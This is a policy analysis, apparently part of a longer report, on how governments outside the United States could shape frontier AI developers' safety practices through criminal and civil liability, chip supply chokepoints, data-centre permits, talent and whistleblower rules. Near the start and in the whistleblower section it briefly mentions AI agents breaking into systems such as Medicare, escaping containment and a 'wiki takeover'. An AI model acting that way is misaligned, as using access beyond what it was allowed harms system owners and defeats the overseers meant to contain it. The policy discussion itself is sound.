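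Most countries have the same problem, because the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as an intentional act. For offences that require intent, even a well-documented risk isn't enough. Some offences require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and that becomes easier to prove with each incident. A company that gave its agents open internet access in May could plausibly say that it didn't expect a break-in, but if it did the same after the July disclosures, it would struggle to make that claim.

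Australia's review of the incident recommended that agencies consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The court would consider the company's precautions rather than anyone's intent, such as whether it had cut off internet access, monitored the agent while it ran, or fixed the weakness that let the last one out.

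Britain and Australia already have offences of this type for bribery. A company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. But those laws require that a person committed the underlying crime. When an AI agent causes the harm, there may be no such person, so the new law would have to define "harmful conduct" by its result, for example entering a computer system without the owner's permission.

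The drafters also have to decide who must prove whether the company took reasonable steps. The recommendation makes the failure to take them part of the offence, so the prosecutor would normally have to prove it, using evidence held in San Francisco. If the company had to prove that its steps were reasonable, as in bribery law, it would have a strong reason to keep good records of its tests. The objection is that this would make it easier to convict a company that was unlucky, in a field with no agreed standard yet for reasonable containment.

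Legal academics quoted in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* welcomed the idea with reservations. Michael Duffy of Monash University expects difficulty in proving fault and in deciding which harms were foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties would be much more useful, with criminal charges kept for reckless disregard of safety, as in workplace law. Santow is probably right about everyday enforcement, because civil cases have a lower standard of proof and a criminal fine would be no easier to collect in California than a civil one. A criminal conviction, however, could also frighten business customers and complicate government contracts.

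The government has accepted the recommendation, but that commits it only to considering the offence. If Parliament enacts the offence and it covers models still in testing, it will apply to training and internal use. This is the deepest of the six levels, and it is hard to reach under either the Product Liability Directive or the AI Act.

### How much deterrence to expect

The best argument for liability is that the government doesn't have to know which safeguard is missing. A regulator has to specify a test or a procedure, while a developer facing damages can look for the cheapest way to prevent the harm, including ways no official has thought of. Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose documents it would not otherwise publish.

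But developers pay only for the harm that successful claimants can pin on them. Suppose a defect injures 1,000 people like Jana, each with a valid claim for €20,000. If one in ten sues and half of those win, then:

Expected damages = 1,000 × 10% × 50% × €20,000 = €1m

The law covers €20m of harm, but a rational developer would spend only about €1m to prevent it, leaving aside legal fees and bad publicity. Punitive damages can close this gap in the United States, but European courts rarely award them. The better remedy in Europe is collective action, since EU law lets approved consumer groups sue over defective products on behalf of many people at once. If such a case covered 80% of the victims and had the same chance of winning, expected damages would rise to €8m. Health insurers could also raise expected damages, because they have lawyers and can pursue many claims against the same company.

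Slow litigation weakens the incentive further. Seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the parties were still arguing over whether the cases should go ahead. A frontier developer may release several models before a court rules on one of them, so the prospect of damages will have little influence on staff deciding whether to test a model for another month or launch it early.

Liability is worst at deterring the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its shareholders would lose no more from a catastrophe that cost ten times the company's value than from one that just bankrupted it. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer might require evidence of testing before covering a release, but insurers have little history from which to set a price. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, though one of the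 newspaper's sources said the figure was too high. Cover of that size might pay for a group of lawsuits, but not for the damage from a pandemic.

Liability can also discourage testing, since a test that finds a flaw creates evidence for future claimants. The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence helps only if the evidence exists. A law that requires certain tests and records, and puts developers who lack them at a disadvantage in court, would address this problem better than damages alone.

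The clearest evidence that lawsuits can change a product comes from the United States. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, but federal regulators and state attorneys general were also pressing AI companies about children's safety in those weeks. No developer is known to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, or delayed its release, because of a liability claim brought outside the United States.

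That may change once the first claims under the Directive reach court, though probably not before 2028. An official drafting a liability law now can at least avoid the Directive's main gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among the gaps in British policy, and suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty should protect businesses and public bodies as well as individuals, and it should apply to models in testing. The law could also require every developer that sells in the country to name a local representative who can accept court papers and to hold insurance or a deposit from which a successful claimant can collect without going to court in California.

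## Chips, chipmaking machines and data centres

Lawsuits mostly begin after someone has been hurt, but a government that controls something developers need to build models could in theory put pressure on them much earlier. Several of these inputs come from outside the United States, the best known being the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. The Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge, suggests that these machines could be used as a "weapon" to cut any country off from advanced AI chips. The London think tank Chatham House advises middle powers with the right industries to dominate one part of the AI supply chain. Such a part is a chokepoint if so few suppliers control it that they could stop every later step by withholding it.

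There seems to be no prominent case of an outside government using a chokepoint to change how a developer tests, secures or releases its models. So the evidence comes from the structure of the supply chain and from disputes over other issues, mainly exports to China.

### Who holds each step

Making an AI chip takes five main inputs, and the United States holds only the first of them securely:

1. An American company such as Nvidia or Google designs the chip, mostly with American design software.
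2. ASML builds the lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. In the older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion, it competes only with Nikon of Japan, according to Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026.
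3. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Three of them (JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu) make nearly 85% of the EUV type by volume, according to Tom's Hardware, while Digital Today gives them about 90% of the market. A state-backed Japanese fund owns JSR, so Tokyo has an unusually direct hold on it.
4. TSMC of Taiwan prints the chips. It took 72.5% of the revenue of all contract chipmakers in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung in second place, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That figure includes simple chips, and TSMC's share of the best AI processors is higher still.
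5. Two South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of that market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%.

The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where a developer rents or owns the computing. A frontier developer may therefore have no contract with ASML or TSMC. A Dutch minister who wanted to pressure OpenAI would have to do so through a Taiwanese factory, an American chip designer and usually a cloud company.

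### How long a halt would take to reach developers

If the Dutch government stopped approving exports of EUV machines, AI developers' supply of chips would not be affected for about 15 months. Chipmakers would keep running the machines they already own, and a new machine takes perhaps six months to install and bring up to speed. Making and packaging chips with it takes another six months, and getting those chips working in a data centre takes three more.

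The shortage would then build slowly. ASML had delivered roughly 300 EUV machines before 2026 and should deliver about 65 more that year, bringing chipmakers' total to about 365. It plans to raise its yearly capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028, which would mean about 85 new machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. With a halt, chipmakers would end 2027 with 365 machines instead of 450, and 15 months later they would be supplying 19% fewer chips than they would have without it.

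Developers would still have all the computing they had bought before. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI (October 2026) estimates in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months". If the total in use grows at the same rate, and AI keeps its present share of chip production, the effects can be worked out for a halt in machines and for a much harsher measure, a halt in finished AI chips:

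| Time since the halt began | Computing lost if machines stop | Computing lost if finished chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 20% |
| 12 months | None | 50% |
| 27 months | 7% | 84% |
| 39 months | 20% | 94% |

The percentages compare developers' computing with what they would have had without the halt. For finished chips, the calculation assumes that three months' supply is already on its way:

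Computing left after one year = 2.5^0.25 ÷ 2.5^1 = 1.26 ÷ 2.5 = 50%

In both cases, developers keep at least as much computing power as they started with, so a company could continue selling its current models and train another of the same size.

More than three years without new EUV machines would put developers only about three months behind, because the industry can make up the resulting 20% loss in that time if computing grows 2.5-fold a year. If computing grew only 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be about four months.

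These figures could be too low, because newer chips need more layers of EUV printing, so part of the growth assumed in the calculation also depends on new machines. They could also be too high, because AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for the remaining capacity, in which case the halt would mostly hurt people who buy phones.

ASML could disrupt chip production faster by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts. It earned €2.8bn from servicing and upgrading existing machines in the second quarter of 2026. Dylan says engineers can learn some of the skills involved, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the EUV light source, only from experience. Without that help, the machines would gradually fail. But the same machines also make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment, including European products.

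Taiwan could act even faster, but it would risk more. TSMC had revenue of about $40bn in the second quarter of 2026, and Taiwan relies on American arms. A Taiwanese government seems very unlikely to put either at risk over any safety demand.

### Four things that would have to be true

For a chokepoint to give an outside government leverage over safety practice, the following would all have to hold:

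1. The government can act alone.
2. The loss falls on the developers it wants to influence.
3. It can aim its demand at particular practices and check the result.
4. It can bear the retaliation.

The Netherlands can refuse an export licence without anyone's permission, but the US could retaliate by stopping ASML from making EUV machines for anyone. ASML makes them under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer makes their light source in San Diego. Dylan thinks the best the Dutch could expect from throttling deliveries is mutually assured destruction.

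If South Korea embargoed memory chips, Micron would still make them and would presumably serve American customers first. Japan tried something similar in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of EUV photoresist and two other materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean chipmakers kept producing, partly with photoresist from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, and their government began paying for domestic substitutes. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. JSR is now building a photoresist plant in Taiwan, next to its main customer, which will make another embargo harder to enforce.

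Governments would have more influence if they acted together, because a joint embargo would leave fewer substitutes. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough technology, capital and supply-chain capability to preserve some independence from the United States and China. However, several governments that depend on the United States for their defence would have to agree to the embargo, and they would also have to agree about AI safety.

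The harm from a chip shortage would be hard to confine to particular developers. A general shortage would raise the value of the chips that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have, and the largest developers might gain an advantage over their competitors. Newcomers, universities and smaller countries would be hurt most, and safety institutes that rent computing would also pay more for it.

In principle, a Dutch export licence for a chipmaking machine could bar chips made with it from going to any developer that refuses outside testing. TSMC would have to impose that condition on Nvidia, Nvidia on the cloud companies, and the cloud companies on the developer. The United States already tracks chips through a similar chain to keep them from Chinese companies, but it does so with a large export-control bureaucracy and power over every firm that uses American technology, neither of which the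 Netherlands has. Dutch officials would also have to find out whether the developer had really tested its model, which is no easier for them than for the AI Office.

These problems of aim and verification would not matter to a government that only wanted to slow AI down. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls export controls on ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move" for countries that expect to lose from AI. But the calculation above suggests that the controls would delay AI progress by only a few months, and a developer that fell behind might test its next model less in order to catch up.

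### What ASML was worth to the Dutch

The best test of the fourth condition is the negotiation between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments about it. The Americans wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling DUV immersion machines to China, and the Dutch would not have done so as soon on their own.

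In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. The US and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and in June the Dutch imposed controls on the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over some older machines from the Dutch company ASML, although they were made in the Netherlands. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, which put those exports back under Dutch law.

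The Dutch appear to have had some leverage in these negotiations. An American official publicly called the 2022 US restrictions, which also hurt American firms, a "down payment" to win allies over. ASML could also keep shipping to China for months after the deal, and China's share of its sales of DUV immersion machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

But the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of ASML's licences in January 2024, soon after the Americans noticed how much the company was shipping. The United States also had a stronger power in reserve, the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". When asked why they hadn't used the rule sooner, American officials mostly cited the value of alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch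 retaliation.

Former American officials may exaggerate how freely they acted, but the outcome fits their account, since the Dutch gave up sales that mattered a great deal to ASML. The Dutch were only trying to resist an American demand. Making a demand of their own, such as asking Washington to let American developers be tested in The Hague, would have been harder. If having ASML hardly helped the Dutch resist, it is unlikely to help them much with a request like that.

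In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, in the same week that the Dutch were lobbying against a bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By 18 November the government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the country would "not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The government was trying to protect ASML, and would probably have made threats if it had been confident that the company gave it leverage.

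The Dutch position has improved in one respect, because customers want more machines than ASML can build, even with its planned expansion (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If the government held up a delivery to one chipmaker, ASML could sell the machine to another and lose little. guywj argues in *The Limits of Leverage* that cutting off even one market would erode ASML's business, because the company has so few customers and learns so much from them. That argument is still good against a long embargo but weaker against a short delay. However, a delay wouldn't single out a developer with poor safety practices, because every large chipmaker's chips end up with many developers.

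### Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch learned how quickly retaliation can reach a country's own industries. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that cost a few cents and go into almost every car. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block the company's decisions, citing serious management failings and a risk that Europe would lose its technology.

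China banned exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October. About 70% of the chips the company made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban stopped most of them from reaching customers. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

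According to guywj, the dispute proves that having useful companies can expose a country to more pressure, not less. That lesson applies a little less well to AI, because the opponent was China and the Dutch weren't withholding anything. But the dispute shows that a government can have legal authority over a company, its headquarters and its factory and still not control the product. An official who thinks the country holds a chokepoint should trace where every later production step happens, including cheap ones such as packaging, before making a threat.

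### What American chip controls did to Chinese developers

The United States comes much closer to meeting the four conditions than the Netherlands. It controls the design of the best chips and can bar specific companies from getting them. Since October 2022 it has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so their experience shows what long-running restrictions can do when the country imposing them has strong control over supply.

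For years, Chinese developers got around export controls on Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026). "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centres.

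Moonshot's forecast, like nearly everything else known about the controls, is about pace. After four years of the controls, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026). Nobody knows how far ahead or behind Chinese developers would be without the controls. Some Chinese developers have responded by getting more out of each chip, which guywj cites as an example of how a chokepoint can speed up innovation elsewhere.

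The controls weren't meant to change safety practices, and they don't reward developers for improving them. A Chinese developer that let outsiders test its models for a month would get no more chips than one that did no testing. The controls show that a government can make computing scarce for a whole industry without making any model safer, but they don't show that offering chips in exchange for better safety practices would fail.

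The United States has come closer to making a conditional offer in its dealings with friendly countries. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and gave data-centre operators easier access to chips if they met American security standards. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before most of it took effect. The framework is a reasonable model for writing a conditional offer, because the operator gets something it wants and an inspector can check whether it has met the condition. It is not a precedent for an outside government, though, because the condition concerned the security of data centres and came from the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

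### Conditions on data centres abroad

More governments can offer land and electricity for data centres than control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. A data centre also puts part of a developer's activity inside the country, where local law applies to the building and the people who run it. This could fill a gap in the EU's market rules, because if a developer tests an unreleased agent in a local data centre, the government can regulate the test even if the model never goes on sale.

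The owner of a data centre loses money quickly if the site stands idle. Suppose that one gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50bn to build and equip, and that the owner writes this off over five years. A 200-megawatt site would then cost $10bn, and its owner would lose about $167m for each idle month. Two idle months would cost more than a year of defying the EU, which the earlier example put at $200m. But the owner is often a cloud or property company, in which case the developer would suffer only if it couldn't find the same computing elsewhere.

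The government of the country where the data centre stands can attach terms in several places:

| Where the term goes | What it could require | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permit | Notice before anyone uses the site to train a model above a set size | Training or internal use |
| Grid connection | Reports on power use, and equipment to cut it in an emergency | Reporting, and the ability to stop a run |
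| Security licence | Protection of model weights against named attackers, and prompt reports of theft or escape | Security and incident reports |
| Public land or funding | Access and computing time for the country's safety institute | Outside testing |

European governments already use some of these powers, though not for AI safety. Data centres took about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and in December 2025 the Irish energy regulator decided that large new ones must provide generation or batteries to match their demand. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, larger cloud and data-centre companies must warn the authorities of a significant cybersecurity incident within 24 hours and follow up within 72. A government could use the same reporting system for the theft of model weights or the escape of an AI agent from a data centre.

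A government that regulates data centres' energy use couldn't necessarily use the same legal powers to impose AI safety terms. An energy regulator can refuse a connection that would overload the grid, but a court would probably stop it from refusing one because a developer had tested its models poorly for biological risks. Australia's standards for data centres are one sign that governments want more than efficient cooling, but terms about AI safety will usually need their own basis in law or in a contract.

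The United Arab Emirates shows that such a country can gain access to chips but may have to accept US conditions in return. Leicht credits it with recognising that it had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and with bargaining the United States into changing its export rules. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as the main user. That November the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

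The Emirates used its bargaining power to get computing power, and Washington set the safety terms. This will be common, because a country that wants the newest American chips needs the American government's approval. Leicht reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said exports might be easier to approve if American firms ran the data centres. If a foreign government demanded access to the models in those data centres, the operator could face conflicting demands from that government and from Washington, which controls the chips.

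A government's leverage over a data centre also depends on when it sets its conditions. Before construction, the developer can take its money to a neighbouring country, so a government that asks for a lot may get no data centre. After construction, the developer can't move the building, but an engineer can send a training run or an agent test to Texas the same afternoon, which would leave the country with the least sensitive work. New conditions at that stage would also frighten other investors.

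An official should therefore put the safety terms in the first permit or contract, with a date for reviewing them, and choose terms that are much less burdensome than moving elsewhere. Prompt incident reports and protection for model weights would qualify, and the owner already has its own reasons to want the weights protected. Asking for some control over training would be worth trying only where the site is so large or its power so cheap that the developer can't replace it. Neighbours with similar sites, such as the Nordic countries, could agree on the same terms so that a developer had less to gain from playing them off against each other. The contract should also bind whoever rents the computing, since an agreement with the data centre's owner alone wouldn't commit the company that trains the models.

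## Talent and the location of research teams

Unlike data centres, the people who train frontier models can move to another employer or country within weeks. A government can try to attract them or hire them into its own safety institute. It can also protect those who report wrongdoing and apply its employment and company law to developers' local offices. It could stop its own nationals from leaving, though few governments would consider this. Such measures could in principle affect safety practices in training and testing, which market rules struggle to reach.

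### Who works for the American developers

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to a Georgetown University research centre cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born, but they give no source, and Just Security notes that the companies don't publish such figures.

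Leaks have revealed where some of Meta's AI researchers come from. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all 11 researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg first named for the company's superintelligence lab in June 2025 were immigrants educated abroad, and that seven were born in China. City Journal reports that an internal roster of the 44-person unit listed 33 foreign-born members, 21 of them Chinese.

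In its October 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic called talent "one of our most important advantages" and warned that immigration policy could make recruitment harder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). In 2025, the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for some applications for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Courts have blocked the fee, but the government has appealed and proposed a second one of $103,265. Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI policy might lead the government to target its staff's visas (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*).

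The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals responded to earlier limits on H-1B visas by hiring more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. Another government could therefore bring more AI research under its own law by issuing visas within days to anyone a frontier developer wanted to transfer there, although the developer could choose a different country.

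Persuading established researchers to leave American employers is harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that most top Chinese-born researchers already in the United States were staying there, while a growing share of new ones seemed to be staying in China. Other governments would therefore probably have more success recruiting researchers early in their careers.

### The offices abroad

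London has the largest concentration of these offices outside the United States. OpenAI had roughly 200 people there in April 2026, when it leased a new office with room for 544 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Google has more staff there. 高 reports that it expects several thousand people to work at its London sites on Gemini, Search and YouTube, so not all of them will be AI researchers.

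OpenAI has more than 120 employees in Ireland and plans at least 450 new jobs there with government support, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*. Anthropic's Zurich office reportedly focuses on research. In September 2025 the company planned to hire more than 100 people across Zurich, London and Dublin, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025). Meta and Google DeepMind both do research in Paris, but recent headcounts for those teams are harder to find.

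A small office can lose its whole research team at once. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it had hired three senior researchers from Google DeepMind to open a Zurich office, and all three left for Meta about six months later. A host country can also benefit when researchers leave. In 2023, former Google DeepMind and Meta employees founded Mistral in Paris, which gave France a developer of its own.

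### What local law can do with an office

British company law already requires OpenAI's subsidiary to file accounts, which are the source of Ingham's figures. According to the accounts, the subsidiary spent £117.8m on research and development in 2025, up from £48.2m the year before, and charged the work to its American parent. A government could also require such a subsidiary to report its safety-relevant research, for instance whether its staff test unreleased agents and who supervises them.

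Company law has much less influence over decisions at headquarters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Delaware law governs those directors. A British or Irish court can hold a local subsidiary's directors to their duties, but those directors probably don't decide when a model is ready for release.

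Public money offers little leverage either. OpenAI's British subsidiary received a research tax credit of £4.7m in 2025, which is 4% of its research spending and about what two of its London employees cost. If the government made that credit conditional on outside testing, OpenAI could give it up. Ireland may have a slightly better chance because it is still negotiating over jobs that don't exist yet. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, notes that Dublin is losing other technology jobs, which will make Irish ministers reluctant to ask for much.

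Employment law can also affect whether staff are free to join a safety institute. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to non-compete agreements lasting up to a year, which Californian law would not enforce. These agreements mainly concern moves to rival companies, but a government could pass a law barring employers from enforcing them against researchers who join a public testing body.

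Pay is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's London staff cost an average of £2.3m each in 2025, mostly in share awards. A safety institute that paid its researchers £150,000 could hire 15 of them for the cost of one OpenAI employee. It therefore has to recruit people who care about something besides pay, and AISI has done so. Geoffrey Irving, who joined to lead its research, had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

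### Google DeepMind in London

Britain is the only outside country that has had a frontier team as important as DeepMind on its territory. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and kept its head office there after Google bought it in 2014. Its staff have helped to build Google's most capable models, so a British law on training or internal use could apply to their work even if Google never sold those models in Britain.

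Suppose Parliament required any company whose British staff run an unreleased agent with internet access to notify AISI first. The duty would apply to DeepMind's researchers in King's Cross. Google could avoid it by having colleagues in California run the agent, but if the notice took an hour to write, moving the work would be more trouble than complying. If the law let AISI delay the run by a month, Google would probably move the work.

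Britain is not known to have used DeepMind's location to change a safety practice. The government attached no conditions to the company's 2014 sale to Google, though since 2022 it has had the power to review sales of AI companies on national security grounds. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, but the ruling was against the trust and concerned privacy. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing its safety tests, they relied on a voluntary promise Google had made in Seoul.

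AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind is also voluntary. AISI's best-documented pre-release tests are of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in California. If location had given Britain special influence, AISI would probably have better access to Google's models than to theirs.

Britain may also have missed its best chance. In August 2026 Google concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the work, moved to California, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took a strategic role as chairman. Some London staff left. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes two competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back. The move to California appears to have been about speed and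 competition, and nobody has linked it to British regulation.

Google says London remains an important hub, and in November it announced plans to buy another building beside its existing offices there (Alessi, 2026, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*). A large research staff will therefore stay under British law, but more of the people who decide what to release now work in California.

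### Could a whole developer leave the United States?

A government might hope to attract an entire company, particularly one that has quarrelled with Washington as badly as Anthropic has. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from a Californian AI safety organisation, argues that the president could stop this and probably would. The argument goes as follows:

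1. To escape American control, a developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it kept relying on an American cloud company, Washington could still cut it off.
2. The president can block most of this without Congress. Taking advanced chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, so export controls apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving a foreign interest after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.
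3. The company couldn't leave secretly. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need millions.
4. If it left without those assets, it would lose its computing, its American investors, its banks and its models. What its staff could remember would not be enough to keep up with competitors.
5. Politicians of both parties regard AI leadership as a matter of national security, and would treat the departure much as they would treat Lockheed Martin moving to Canada.

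Redwood Research concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to leave when American politicians propose to regulate them.

The legal case has some weak points. American courts have ruled against the tariffs Trump imposed under IEEPA, though Redwood Research replies that those were taxes, while the act is meant for blocking transactions. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which is one reason federal judges stopped Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too. But the exemption doesn't cover exports already controlled for national security, and the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could place a model under such controls with a single letter.

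Another objection is that the administration may not care enough to act, since it has allowed sales of advanced chips to China. Redwood Research answers that Nvidia's profits from those sales stay in the United States, while a departing developer would take its profits with it. The government can also reverse a chip policy, but it could not easily make a company come back.

The stronger objection is that a developer could leave gradually. Today's chips will be obsolete in a few years, so it could put its new data centres and new staff abroad and leave the old ones behind. The US government already lets American developers expand overseas. But the developer would still need American-designed chips, and the government could refuse to license them once it understood the plan. Redwood Research's conclusion therefore holds for any developer that wants to stay at the frontier, at least under a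 president who wants to stop the move.

Individual researchers can leave much more freely than companies can. Mistral's founders left American companies' Paris offices without objection from the US government, but they had to start again without their employers' models or chips, and Mistral has not caught up with the leading American companies. Foreign governments therefore have less control over where research is done than the developer's home government has. The United States can probably stop Anthropic from moving to London, but Britain has no obvious way to stop Google from moving its London team's work to California.

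### Reports from inside

A local employee can tell a regulator things it would not learn by questioning the company. The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the Office can send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

The EU's whistleblower directive provides the protection against retaliation that began in August. It covers employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. If someone reports a breach and is then treated badly at work, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. A confidentiality agreement can't remove these rights. Going to the press is protected only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the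 public.

If an engineer in Dublin told the AI Office that a company had left a failed containment test out of its Model Report, the Office could use Article 91 to demand that test by name and date. Someone inside OpenAI could have told the Commission about the wiki takeover weeks before researchers exposed it. No enforcement step is publicly known to have begun with a whistleblower, though a regulator would have good reason to keep that secret.

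Researchers in London and Zurich have to rely on British and Swiss law for whistleblower protection. Britain protects workers who report certain dangers or breaches of law to bodies on an official list, and ministers could make sure the list includes AISI for AI risks. Switzerland has no general whistleblower law for private companies, because its parliament rejected one in 2020.

Whistleblowers also risk losing a lot of money. Share awards at OpenAI's British subsidiary averaged about £1.5m per employee in 2025, and a right to sue may not reassure someone who expects to lose that much. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but the EU pays them nothing. If it paid even 1% of a $1.5bn fine, roughly the maximum for Anthropic from January, a whistleblower would receive $15m.

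### Preventing people from leaving

China uses coercive talent policies. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

These limits may keep knowledge in the country, but no developer is known to have tested or secured its models better because of them. They could also deter researchers abroad from coming home at a time when, according to the Carnegie Endowment, China's industry is attracting them more strongly. Most democratic governments couldn't legally copy the policy, since the main UN treaty on civil rights guarantees the freedom to leave any country, with narrow exceptions.

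### What talent has changed

Researchers have sometimes changed the practices of companies that needed them. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an AI ethics board a condition of selling to Google. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

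A government with a developer's researchers on its territory gains their bargaining power only if it can persuade them to refuse work or resign over its demand. No foreign government is known to have changed a frontier developer's safety practices this way, or by threatening to make an office harder to run.

The indirect effect of hosting research teams is much better documented. AISI's skilled testers helped Britain get access to Mythos months before the EU did. DeepMind probably contributed by giving London a pool of researchers for AISI to recruit from. An official with a limited budget should therefore hire a few dozen skilled testers before subsidising another research office, because testers can also write better questions for a regulator, check a developer's answers and recognise when a report from inside a company is serious.

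## How the host country can respond, and how to prepare

The tools described so far all put pressure on American companies, and the American government can respond. It can punish the government that applied the pressure, cut that country off from the models, or support a developer that refuses to comply. There are recent examples of each, though hardly any began with a dispute over AI safety.

### Tariffs, trade investigations and visa bans

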